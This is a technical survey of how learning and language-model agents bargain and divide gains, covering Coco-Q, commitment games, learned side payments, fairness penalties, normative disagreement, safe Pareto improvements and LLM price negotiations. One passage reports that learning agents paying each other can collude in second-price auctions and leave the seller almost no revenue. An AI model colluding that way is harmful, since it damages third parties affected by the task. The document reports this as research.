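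Kalai and colleagues give the sellers a shared coin that neither can bias. Each seller submits a plan, a secret number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans differ, the fallbacks take effect. If they match, the sellers add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. They play AB if the result is below one half and BA otherwise. As long as one seller chooses its number at random, the result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number the other submits. Either seller can also choose a location without committing.

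Commitments of this kind let two agents reach any feasible, individually rational pair of payoffs in equilibrium. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds commitments to reveal private information and gives conditions for a similar result.

These results assume that the submitted program controls the agent. If Agent 2's owner could show one program and run another, Agent 1 would be relying on an ordinary promise. The sellers would need some way to tie the action to the code, such as a trusted computer that runs both programs and an airport that admits only the cart the program sends.

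Even then, the agents have to coordinate. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with many contracts. Each can sign any contract, but a sale happens only if both sign the same one. Talking beforehand makes this fairly likely, although nothing they say is binding. The vendors could sign a contract for (70, 140) or one for (55, 170), so they still need a target to choose between the two.

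## Can learning agents find the target in games with many steps?

So far, the sellers have faced the same payoff table every day. But what agents do today often changes the choices they have tomorrow. For example, a seller might spend its takings on a second cart or lose its permit after a complaint. A *stochastic game* represents this with a set of *states*. In each state, both agents choose actions, which determine their *rewards* for that step and the chance of moving to each possible next state. An agent's payoff is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step.

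Agents that don't know the rules of such a game can learn from experience. *Q-learning*, a standard method for a single agent, estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each state. When the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate in the new state).

The last term assumes that the agent can pick its best action next time. With two agents, each agent's payoff from the new state also depends on what the other does. A two-agent version therefore needs a rule for how much each agent will get from the new state, and a solution target can provide one.

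### Learning the coco value

Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, use the coco value as this rule. They assume that the agents can make binding agreements and side payments. The algorithm keeps two estimates, one per agent, for every pair of actions in every state. The estimates for a state form a payoff table, which has a coco value like any other. After the agents take the pair of actions a in state x and arrive in state x′, agent i's estimate changes as follows:

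Q_i(x, a) ← (1 − α) × Q_i(x, a) + α × (r_i + γ × coco_i(x′)).

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the next state is one day of the vendors game, and γ is 0.9. The coco value of that day is (95, 145), so after discounting it adds (85.5, 130.5) to whatever the sellers earn today. If they earn (20, 30) today, the estimates move towards (105.5, 160.5). If the estimates start at zero and the step size is 0.1, they become (10.55, 16.05).

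The value of a later state can change who has bargaining power in an earlier one. Suppose the sellers need a joint permit, which the city issues only if both sign an application the day before. Without it, they earn nothing. On the day of the application, both signing is therefore worth (85.5, 130.5), and every other outcome is worth (0, 0). Either seller can prevent the other from getting ahead by refusing to sign, so the coco value splits the largest total, $216, equally into (108, 108). Agent 2 pays Agent 1 $22.50 for its signature, and then the usual $55 the next day.

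*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for these payments. In each state, an agent receives its value in that state minus what it expects from the agreed actions, including the discounted value of the next state. The payments always add up to zero. In the permit example, Agent 1 receives $108 − $85.50 = $22.50. It should collect this before it signs, because the next day's coco value doesn't account for the signature.

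### Why the estimates converge

Chen and colleagues' proof for two agents follows the sum of their values and the difference between them, instead of following each agent separately. Let S(x) be the sum in state x and D(x) be Agent 1's lead. Since the coco value gives the agents (S + D)/2 and (S − D)/2, updating every state once changes the two quantities independently:

- S(x) becomes the largest value of r1 + r2 + γ·S(x′) over all pairs of actions.
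- D(x) becomes the minimax value of the zero-sum game with payoffs r1 − r2 + γ·D(x′).

If the next state is random, both expressions use its average.

Suppose every estimate of S is wrong by at most $100, and γ is 0.9. Each total in the first calculation is then wrong by at most $90, and so is the largest of them. The minimax value of the zero-sum game is also wrong by at most $90, because changing every payoff by at most $90 cannot change that value by more. Each round of updates therefore shrinks the largest possible error by 10%, wherever the estimates started. Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*, and it has exactly one stable result.

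If the sellers play the vendors game every day, there is only one state. If the estimates start at zero, the first update gives (95, 145) and the second gives (180.5, 275.5). The estimates approach (950, 1450), ten times the value of a single day, and come within 1% after 44 updates.

A learner that updates only its estimate for the state and actions it has just experienced must also keep trying every pair of actions in every state, and must shrink its step size over time so that chance events average out. Sodomka and colleagues prove that Coco-Q converges.

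The argument depends on having only two agents, because the sum and difference of two values contain the same information as the values themselves. With three agents, the corresponding calculation uses four numbers, the total and each agent's lead over the other two, and reducing these to three values in every state loses information. In the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, Kuhnle, Richley and Perez-Lavin (2023) found that two natural extensions of Coco-Q agree for two agents but can differ for three. In a three-agent example from the 2026 version, the agent closest to its goal receives total payments of 64 under one extension and 88 under the other.

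### Comparison with other learning rules

Other algorithms use an equilibrium of the new state instead of its coco value, but a state may have several equilibria with different payoffs. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested a rule based on the Nash equilibrium in two games where agents move around a grid. Learning always converged in the first game, which had a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. Even so, pairs of agents using the rule were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than pairs using ordinary Q-learning.

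Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, use correlated equilibria, in which both agents receive advice from a shared random device. They prove that some versions of their algorithm converge in games of pure conflict and in games where the agents always get the same reward. For other games, they rely on experiments. The coco value is calculated by splitting a two-player game into one game of each of these kinds. Every two-player game can be split this way, which is why Coco-Q can have a convergence guarantee for all two-player games.

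Chen and colleagues compared the rules on repeated Chicken and several grid games. In the grid games, the reward is usually 100 for reaching a goal, −1 for each move, and −0.1 for waiting. Only one agent can occupy a square at a time, so an agent may have to wait for another to pass. In two-player Chicken, the coco rule had the agents cooperate every time. The correlated-equilibrium rule had both cooperate half of the time and each agent defect alone a quarter of the time. In most of the other games, which had three or more players, the correlated-equilibrium rule did not converge, while the coco rule converged in every game.

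This comparison partly reflects the assumptions behind each rule. The coco rule can choose mutual cooperation because it is defined for agents that will keep an agreement, whereas in a correlated equilibrium each agent must have a reason to follow the advice it receives. Chen and colleagues also gave every algorithm the rules of the game and calculated the values directly, so their results show which solution rules give stable answers, but not how much experience two agents would need to learn those answers.

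### Finding equilibria that meet a bargaining target

If nobody can enforce an agreement, the agents need a joint plan that neither would gain by breaking. Mac Dermed and Isbell, in *Solving Stochastic Games* (2009), compute such plans and let the user choose the bargaining rule that selects among them. They illustrate the problem with a game in which the agents take turns to pass or exit:

- If Agent 1 exits, the payoffs are (1, −2).
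- If Agent 2 exits, the payoffs are (2, −1).
- Passing earns nothing, and γ is 0.9 per turn.

Suppose Agent 2 expects Agent 1 to exit on its next turn. Agent 2 should exit first, because losing 1 now is better than losing 2 a turn later, which is worth −1.8 after discounting. But if Agent 1 expects Agent 2 to exit, Agent 1 should pass and wait to receive 2. If Agent 2 expects Agent 1 to pass, it has no reason to exit, so Agent 1 should exit. A learner that stores one value per state and always takes the action that looks best will cycle through these choices indefinitely.

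Mac Dermed and Isbell instead store a set of payoff pairs for each state, a method that Murray and Gordon introduced in 2007. Each set starts too large. The algorithm repeatedly removes pairs that no equilibrium could produce, given the sets for the possible next states, until the sets almost stop changing. The agents can remember whether anyone has broken the plan, so plans can include punishments.

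On Agent 1's first turn, the remaining set is a triangle with corners (1, −2), (1, −0.5) and (1.8, −0.9). The agents reach (1.8, −0.9) if Agent 1 passes and Agent 2 then exits. If Agent 2 passed instead, Agent 1 would exit on the next turn, which would be worse for Agent 2.

If the disagreement outcome is that Agent 1 exits immediately, the Nash bargaining solution for the triangle is (1.8, −0.9) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is about (1.63, −0.82).

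With binding agreements and side payments, the coco value of the same turn is (1.95, −1.05). The plan is the same as under the Nash solution, but Agent 2 also makes payments worth 0.15 overall, because Agent 1 could secure a lead of 3 by exiting immediately. Coco-Q has no difficulty with this game because the agents are bound to a plan, so Agent 1 doesn't have to predict whether Agent 2 will exit.

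Mac Dermed and Isbell's algorithm is approximate, but they prove a limit on its error. If the algorithm stops when no set changes by more than ε, neither agent can gain more than ε/(1 − γ) by cheating, and no exact equilibrium is better for both agents than the chosen target. With γ at 0.9 and ε at $1, an agent could gain at most $10. The algorithm needs the full rules of the game in advance, so it is a planning method rather than a learning method. The agents must also be able to communicate and see each other's actions.

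### Learners that pay each other

Other researchers give each agent a way to influence the other and let learning determine how the gains are divided. In Yang and colleagues' 2020 algorithm, agents learn what rewards to give each other to encourage cooperation. Kuhnle and colleagues point out that this work does not define what each agent's position is worth or analyse whether the payments converge. Convergence is difficult because each agent's best action depends on the rewards the other offers, and those offers keep changing as the other agent learns.

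Agents that learn payments in this way could cooperate without reaching the coco value's split. In a two-agent version of the escape room, one of Chen and colleagues' test games, one agent loses 1 by holding a lever while the other gains 10 by leaving through the door. The agents have the same options, so the coco value splits the total of 9 equally, which requires the agent at the door to pay the other 5.5. But an agent whose alternative is to stay in the room and earn nothing would hold the lever for any payment above 1. Learned payments could therefore settle at 1.1 or at 5.5, and either would get the door open.

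Contracts make reward transfers between agents more predictable. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proposed *formal contracts* for learning agents. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agents exchange rewards according to whether a predefined contract counts their actions as cooperation or defection. How the contract defines cooperation and defection matters in an asymmetric game.

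Suppose the sellers' contract counts going to the beach as defection, and a seller who goes must pay the other a $55 fine. If both go, the fines cancel out.

| Cell | Fine for going to the beach | Payment only at AB |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 20, 40 | 20, 40 |
| AB | 95, 145 | 95, 145 |
| BA | 45, 135 | 100, 80 |
| BB | 50, 100 | 50, 100 |

Under the fine, AB gives the sellers their coco value, and neither would gain by moving. But BA is also an equilibrium, and it is worse for both. Agent 1 would get only $20 by joining Agent 2 at the airport, and Agent 2 would get only $100 by joining Agent 1 at the beach. Two learners that start at BA could stay there.

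Under the second contract, Agent 2 pays $55 only when the sellers play AB. The beach is then better for Agent 2 whatever Agent 1 does, and when Agent 2 is at the beach, Agent 1 does better at the airport. AB is therefore the only equilibrium, so simple learners should find it. However, whoever writes this contract must already know the target plan. A payment of $15 or $90 would also lead the learners to AB, so learning would not correct a badly chosen division.

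Kolumbus and colleagues show what payments between learning algorithms may arise when the algorithms' owners choose them selfishly. In the lopsided prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, Agent 1's owner can offer Agent 2 a payment for cooperating that is just over the 1/3 it gets from mutual defection. Agent 2 then learns to cooperate and Agent 1 learns to defect. Agent 1 gets about 1.67 and Agent 2 about 0.33, so the owner that offers the payment keeps almost the entire gain.

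As we saw, the total falls from 2 to 1 if the other owner pays instead. Kolumbus and colleagues find that in the symmetric dilemmas they analyse, the worst equilibrium with payments still achieves at least half of the largest possible total. They find no such minimum in asymmetric dilemmas, because one of the two equilibria can be worth arbitrarily less than the other. Which owner pays therefore matters more in asymmetric dilemmas.

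Payments between learners can also harm third parties. In auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, Kolumbus and colleagues find that agents who pay each other may collude fully and leave the seller with almost no revenue. This outcome is efficient for the agents, but not for everyone their actions affect.

### Why rewarding equality can backfire

Another approach is to add a penalty for unfair outcomes to each agent's reward, hoping that the agents will learn to cooperate. Demir and colleagues study this approach in *sequential social dilemmas*, stochastic games in which selfish behavior at each step can harm everyone over time. They argue that the usual penalties compare raw rewards, which makes sense only if the agents are alike.

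One such term is *inequity aversion*. It first calculates a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. For two agents, the adjusted reward is then

reward − α × (how far the agent is behind) − β × (how far it is ahead),

where α and β here set the strength of each penalty. Another, *social value orientation*, compares the two running totals as an angle and penalises deviations from a chosen angle. An angle of 45 degrees means equal rewards, which Agent 2 would reject in the vendors game without side payments.

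Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The table shows years in prison as negative payoffs. The last column rescales each agent's payoffs so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1.

| Agent 1's action, Agent 2's action | Raw payoffs | Rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
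| C, D | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| D, C | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| D, D | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Both agents face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting shortens an agent's own sentence by one year whatever the other does. But Agent 2 always gets the longer sentence. Suppose α is 1 and Agent 1 cooperates. In a single round, Agent 2's adjusted reward is −6 − 5 = −11 if it cooperates and −5 − 2 = −7 if it defects. With the fairness term, Agent 2 gains 4 by defecting instead of 1, because defecting also narrows the gap between the sentences by sending Agent 1 to prison for longer.

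The vendors would respond the same way. At AB with no payment, Agent 1 is $160 behind Agent 2, compared with $50 at BB. If α is 1, Agent 1's incentive to leave the airport grows from $10 to $120.

Demir and colleagues' first change is to compare rescaled rewards. If both prisoners cooperate, each scores 0.67 and neither is penalized. If Agent 2 defects alone, it is ahead by 1 on the new scale, so the penalty now reduces its gain from defecting by β. Agent 2 will cooperate if β is greater than 1.

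This correction resembles the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which also measures each agent against its own range, but it starts from the agent's worst payoff instead of the disagreement point. In the vendors game, Agent 1's payoffs range from $20 to $100 and Agent 2's from $40 to $200. The efficient lottery that gives them equal scores pays them $70 and $140 on average, the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But an agent that isn't told its range has to estimate it, and Demir and colleagues use its lowest and highest running totals so far. If the agents have only ever shared the beach, their running totals rise steadily towards a limit, so each is always at its own maximum and scores 1. Because the scores are equal, the rescaled term measures no unfairness and gives the agents no reason to try anything else.

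The second change gives agents different weights, so that those with more influence on their surroundings face a stronger demand to cooperate. The third replaces direct access to other agents' rewards with feedback each agent can get locally. Demir and colleagues tested all three changes on asymmetric versions of well-known sequential dilemmas. They report that cooperation emerged faster than with existing methods, and that agents with local feedback did as well as agents with full information.

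These results apply to a narrower kind of asymmetry than the vendors'. Demir and colleagues require that both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and to taking turns at defecting alone. Their agents differ in how much they gain from cooperating, but the same outcome counts as mutual cooperation for both. If going to the airport counts as cooperation in the vendors game, mutual cooperation gives payoffs of (20, 40) and mutual defection gives (50, 100). The vendors do best by going to different places, and a fairness term of this kind doesn't specify which vendor should get the beach.

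Demir and colleagues review studies of human players, which also find that unequal rewards reduce cooperation. Several find that disadvantaged players defect more often, while another finds that players with high rewards are especially unlikely to cooperate. A designer therefore can't assume that only the disadvantaged agent needs an extra incentive.

### What each method has to observe and enforce

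The methods place different demands on the agents and on whoever runs the system.

| Method | What it has to observe | What makes the agents comply |
|---|---|---|
| Coco-Q | Both agents' actions and rewards | A binding agreement with side payments |
| Mac Dermed and Isbell's algorithm | The rules of the game, including both agents' rewards, and any cheating | Punishments within the game |
| Learned incentives | The behavior an agent wants to reward | The rewards themselves, if agents really receive them |
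| Formal contracts | Whether each action counts as cooperation, often according to a central judge | Automatic transfers under the contract |
| Payments between learning algorithms | For the agents, actions and payments; for their owners, the whole payoff table | Payment schedules that the owners cannot quickly change |
| Inequity aversion | Every agent's rewards | The agent's own modified reward |
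| Demir and colleagues' local version | Local feedback only | The agent's own modified reward |

Modified rewards don't require outside enforcement, but the designers must be willing to build them in. If Agent 1's designer includes a fairness term and Agent 2's leaves it out, Agent 2 can defect while Agent 1 keeps cooperating. The principals would need to agree on how to train their agents and have some way to check that both sides comply.

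Coco-Q's convergence guarantee applies to whatever rewards the algorithm receives. Kuhnle and colleagues describe their version as centralised, with a single process calculating values and payments from everyone's rewards. If Agent 2 understates its margin, the algorithm will still converge, but to the coco value of the game with the understated margin, not the actual game.

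## What happens when the two agents aim at different targets?

Two sellers can both be willing to cooperate and still disagree about which result is fair. Suppose they cannot pay each other, and their designers chose different rules. Agent 1 insists on the egalitarian solution, (76.7, 126.7), and Agent 2 insists on the Nash solution, (70, 140). No plan gives Agent 1 $76.70 and Agent 2 $140. If neither gives way, both go to the beach and get (50, 100).

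The dispute is over $6.70 a day for Agent 1 and $13.30 for Agent 2. By refusing to give in, Agent 1 loses $20 and Agent 2 loses $26.70. If Agent 1 had favored the Nash solution and Agent 2 the egalitarian one, they would have avoided the conflict, because they would have asked for only $70 and $126.70, which leaves some money unclaimed.

### Agents trained toward different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in learning agents. It defines a *bargaining problem* as a game with several efficient equilibria that the agents rank differently. A *welfare function* scores outcomes, for example by summing the payoffs. *Normative disagreement* occurs when designers train their agents separately, using welfare functions that favor different outcomes.

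In the simplest example, two agents each choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. The utilitarian rule selects B, the egalitarian rule selects S, and the Nash rule selects a coin toss between the two outcomes. Requiring a welfare function to be impartial, which means treating both agents alike, can at least rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial function would rank (1, 11) above (15, 10).

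The researchers tested two learning methods. In the first, called LOLA, each agent accounts for how its behavior will affect what the other learns. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, trains an agent to maximize a chosen welfare function jointly with a partner, and to punish that partner if it departs from the cooperative plan.

The experiments used four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game each have one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two were the repeated B-or-S game and an asymmetric coin game. In the latter, the agents can collect one kind of coin only by reaching it together, and one agent gains more from it than the other. Always sharing these coins gives the highest total payoff. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the worse-off agent may instead sometimes take another coin for itself.

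Stastny and colleagues paired agents that had trained separately. In the games with one obvious cooperative outcome, the agents usually still cooperated. In the asymmetric games, cooperation fell slightly between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones. LOLA agents, which had no assigned welfare function, also failed in the B-or-S game because separate training runs had settled on different outcomes. In the asymmetric coin game, some tit-for-tat agents treated a partner's pursuit of a different norm as cheating and punished it.

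For the tit-for-tat agents in this coin game, a score of 1 means the best possible result under one of the welfare functions, and 0 means that cooperation failed. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82. When the second agent was inequality-averse, the score was 0.12, but when the agents swapped welfare functions, it was 0.92. The swapped pair probably scored higher because, as with the vendors, agents do not clash when each favors the outcome that is better for the other.

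The proposed remedy was a *norm-adaptive* agent, which has a list of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only behavior that fits none of them. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making one agent norm-adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no function in common.

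But a flexible agent can be exploited. If Agent 1 accepts either rule and Agent 2 accepts only the Nash solution, they always end up at (70, 140), so Agent 2's designer has a reason to leave the egalitarian rule off its list.

Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well two agents can do when each follows its own equilibrium. Suppose Agent 1's egalitarian program earned more than $70 against Agent 2's Nash program. Agent 1 would then gain by using the egalitarian program even if they had agreed on the Nash solution, so that agreement would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, Agent 2 can earn at most $126.70, so the best the two programs can achieve together is (70, 126.7), where each agent gets what it would earn under the other's target.

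These experiments used small games, two welfare functions, a hand-written rule for switching between them, and agents that knew each other's rewards. They show how such failures arise, but not how often current AI agents would fail. The problem also arises in symmetric games. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) points out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium in which one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates 70% of the time, and that strategies from different equilibria typically fail to cooperate with each other.

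### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An agent can accept some bargains it considers unfair without rewarding the other agent for demanding them. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested accepting such a bargain only if the other agent also does worse than it would under a fair one. In a later version, which Samin (2024) explains in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, the agent accepts unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the responder thinks $5 each is fair and is offered $4, it accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if the offer were accepted, so it expects slightly less than $5 and would do better by offering an equal split.

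In the vendors game, Agent 2 gets $100 if Agent 1 refuses. If Agent 1 accepts (70, 140) with probability p, Agent 2 expects 100 + 40p. Agent 1 considers $126.70 fair for Agent 2, so p can be at most 2/3 if Agent 2's expected payoff is not to exceed that amount. The table applies the same calculation to other offers.

| Agent 2's offer | Highest probability of acceptance | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
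| 76.7, 126.7 | 1 | 76.7, 126.7 |
| 70, 140 | 2/3 | 63.3, 126.7 |
| 60, 160 | 4/9 | 54.4, 126.7 |
| 50, 180 | 1/3 | 50, 126.7 |

At these probabilities, Agent 2's expected payoff is the same whatever it demands. If Agent 1 accepts slightly less often, Agent 2 does best by offering the egalitarian solution. If Agent 2 makes its Nash offer anyway, Agent 1 averages $63.30, which is $6.70 less than if it always accepted but $13.30 more than if it always refused.

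Agent 2 can use the same policy. It then accepts Agent 1's egalitarian offer with probability at most 3/4, which gives average payoffs of (70, 120). Suppose a coin toss decides which seller makes a single, final offer. If each offers its own target, they fail to agree about 29% of the time and average (66.7, 123.3). But if each knows the other's policy and cares only about its own payoff, it will offer the other's target, because the other is certain to accept it. They then always agree, and their average payoffs of (73.3, 133.3) are efficient.

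This works only if a refusal is final. Suppose Agent 2 could offer (70, 140) and, if refused, offer (76.7, 126.7) instead. It would average about $135.60, so it should always start with the higher demand. Samin suggested in the discussion of his post that an agent reject every offer until the other side has made its last one. A reader replied that an agent may have a good reason to return with a better offer, such as new information, and that this is hard to distinguish from a bargaining tactic.

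Agent 1 must also know Agent 2's payoffs to calculate the right probability. If it knows nothing about those payoffs, Samin recommends refusing threats altogether. Another reader objected, more fundamentally, that while Agent 1 adopts its policy to influence Agent 2's demand, Agent 2 has the same reason to commit to a demand that doesn't depend on that policy. Samin answers that such a commitment would be a mistake, since Agent 2 would do better by making a fair offer. That is true once Agent 2 knows the policy, but Agent 2 may have committed earlier, expecting Agent 1 to give in.

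In response to Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the *other* considers fair for it. In the vendors game this is (70, 126.7), the same limit that Stastny and colleagues' argument gives. The sellers could achieve it by both going to the beach one day in six and dividing the remaining days between AB and BA. Compared with Agent 1 refusing the Nash offer a third of the time, this gives Agent 1 $6.70 more and leaves Agent 2's payoff unchanged.

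However, an agent's own payoff no longer depends on the target it announces. Agent 2 could claim that (50, 180) is fair and still get $126.70, while Agent 1's payoff would fall to $50. Yudkowsky's version discourages such claims by making each step away from an agent's fair outcome worse for both agents, as in the sequence (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98).

### Bargaining over the rule itself

The sellers could treat the choice between their rules as a new bargaining problem, with lotteries between (76.7, 126.7) and (70, 140) as the options. But they would need a rule to solve that problem too, and the Nash rule still selects (70, 140) while the egalitarian rule selects (76.7, 126.7). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would select a compromise, about (72.9, 134.3), if both sellers accepted it for this purpose.

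They could also toss a coin between the two targets, which gives expected payoffs of (73.3, 133.3). In *Compromises and Fairness*, Räikkä (2024) distinguishes the fairness of splitting the difference from the fairness of the final result. Agent 1 might accept the coin toss as a fair way to compromise while still thinking it deserves more.

The sellers can also bargain in rounds, as Diffractor suggested for games with several ROSE values. They first agree that if talks fail, each will get what the other already concedes, which is (70, 126.7). From this new disagreement point, the Nash solution is (73.3, 133.3) and the egalitarian solution is (74.4, 131.1). These solutions differ by $1.10 for Agent 1 and $2.20 for Agent 2, one sixth of the original differences, and the sellers can repeat the process.

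All of these compromises reward extreme claims. Agent 2 could start by defending the individually rational utilitarian solution, (50, 180), since there are also serious arguments for it. A coin toss between this and the egalitarian solution would give Agent 2 an average of $153.30. In the second round of bargaining, it would get $153.30 under the Nash rule or $144.40 under the egalitarian rule. All of these amounts are more than the $140 it originally wanted.

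### Choosing a rule before the roles are known

Parties can agree on a rule more easily before they know whom it will favor. Suppose two companies plan to enter the hot-dog business, and each is equally likely to have the lower margin. Each would expect to earn $101.70 under the egalitarian solution, $105 under the Nash solution, and $115 under the individually rational utilitarian solution. If both companies care only about their average income, they will choose the utilitarian rule. John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with a similar thought experiment.

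The companies can agree on a rule even if they have some idea of which role each will get. If a company has probability q of becoming Agent 1, its expected income is q·u1 + (1 − q)(280 − 2·u1). When q is below 2/3, this is highest with u1 at its minimum of $50. Both companies therefore prefer the utilitarian rule if each has less than a two-thirds chance of becoming Agent 1. If one company's chance is higher than that, it wants u1 to be as high as possible, and the two disagree again.

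The agreement also has to bind the companies once they learn their roles. Under the utilitarian rule, Agent 1 earns only the $50 it could get without cooperating. A company that dislikes risk might prefer a more equal rule from the start.

Agents that can't talk in advance would have to rely on a shared convention. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, examines an extreme case, in which agents in distant parts of the universe cooperate without any contact. He shows that they can reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. A shared weighted sum is not enough to settle the vendors' dispute, because every lottery between AB and BA gives the same value of 2·u1 + u2. Treutlein suggests the Nash solution as a possible focal point. He argues against maximising the sum of utilities rescaled to a common variance,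 because this can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The sellers can also reduce the harm from their disagreement without resolving it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements* (SPIs) in 2022. An SPI is a change to how agents interact that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done, and sometimes makes them better off. The agents therefore don't need to agree on what would have happened without it.

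One way to construct an SPI is to replace the original game with a better one that has the same strategic structure. Suppose the sellers' demands can lead to three results: (76.7, 126.7) if both name the egalitarian solution, (70, 140) if both name the Nash solution, and (50, 100) if they disagree. Now suppose they find a way to make payments, which raises the largest possible total to $240. They can agree in advance to add $15 to every payoff:

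| Demands | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both egalitarian | 76.7, 126.7 | 91.7, 141.7 |
| Both Nash | 70, 140 | 85, 155 |
| Different | 50, 100 | 65, 115 |

For example, they get (65, 115) after a clash by playing BA and having Agent 1 pay Agent 2 $35. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change what either agent gains by changing its demand. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, they will clash just as often, but each will always be $15 better off.

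Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work out when this kind of SPI exists. Each agent's new payoffs must be a positive multiple of its old ones, plus a constant. Without payments, the sellers cannot improve either of their two agreements for one seller without hurting the other, so both agreements have to stay as they are. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so (50, 100) has to stay too. Payments made an SPI possible because none of the original results used the full $240.

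Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe how the sellers could sell a promise to an outsider. If the sellers clash, they will play AB, keep only (50, 100), and give the buyer the remaining $90. A buyer who thinks the chance of a clash is one half should pay up to $45 for this promise, and the sellers can split the money equally. The buyer must have no influence over what the sellers demand, and the sellers must not learn about each other's intentions from the price.

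Even so, the sellers may disagree about which SPI to use. They could split the extra $30 in the table in many ways other than $15 each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of SPI on random two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. With payments, SPIs existed substantially more often, but the choice among them tended to be more contentious.

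*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) instead uses *renegotiation*, which does not require the new payoffs to rescale the old ones. Each agent submits a program that makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and both programs renegotiate, each proposes better outcomes and they adopt one that both proposed. According to *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), under certain conditions self-interested agents will choose a version of renegotiation in which neither does worse than if it had conceded completely. In the vendors game, this raises the payoffs after a clash from (50, 100) to at least (70, 126.7), without payments.

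But making a clash less harmful may encourage both sellers to insist on their demands. Suppose Agent 2 can either accept the egalitarian solution, for $126.70, or hold out for the Nash solution. If a clash means going to the beach, holding out is worthwhile only if Agent 1 is at least two-thirds likely to give in. But if Agent 2 still gets $126.70 after a clash, it has nothing to lose by holding out. The agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It predicts that agents will join an SPI only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more, and leaves open how they would check this.

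The agenda also warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could rule out SPIs by mistake, for example by making other commitments too early. Its evidence on how well current models reason about these ideas is anecdotal and mostly discouraging. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing models more systematically.

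## How do language-model agents divide gains in unequal negotiations?

In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, each designer chose a welfare function for its agent. An agent built on a language model such as GPT or Claude usually gets only a prompt with its role and an instruction to seek a good deal, so researchers have to let such agents negotiate to find out how they divide gains. Most of the recent experiments use the simplest kind of negotiation, in which a buyer and a seller agree on a price.

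### What a price can reveal

Suppose a seller could get $1 for a bag of rice on the open market, and a buyer would have to pay $2 there. These are their *reservation prices*, the lowest price the seller should accept and the highest the buyer should pay. At a price of p dollars, the seller gains p − 1 and the buyer gains 2 − p, so their gains total $1 at any price.

Each dollar one agent gains costs the other a dollar, as when the vendors can make side payments, so the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all split the gain equally, at a price of $1.50. If the agents can harm each other only by walking away, neither can gain an advantage over the other by doing so, and the coco value also splits the dollar equally. The utilitarian rule is indifferent between all prices from $1 to $2. Of the targets we have considered, only the ROSE value gives a different price. If we treat the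 price as a side payment for handing over the rice, the ROSE value gives the seller only $1, as in the example of the baker.

A model that always settles on $1.50 could therefore be following any of four targets or splitting the difference, while one that settles on $1.30 is following none of them. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which describes a test environment for negotiating agents, notes that the price cancels out when we add the two sides' utilities, so it only redistributes the gains. Other contract terms can increase the total if the two sides value them differently.

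Price negotiations can still show what leads agents to divide gains unequally, such as one side having better information, a more capable model or a stronger bargaining position.

### Who gains from private information?

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over ten cheap groceries, including rice, soap and tuna. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, and each model played both buyer and seller. In each round, the two agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the average of the two. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing.

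Each of the five models played 320 negotiations, 80 under each of four conditions. The table shows how far the average price was from the midpoint, as a fraction of the total gain, with the range across models.

| Who knows both reservation prices | Average price | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 0.00 to 0.07 below the midpoint | Buyer, slightly |
| Only the seller | 0.08 to 0.21 below | Buyer |
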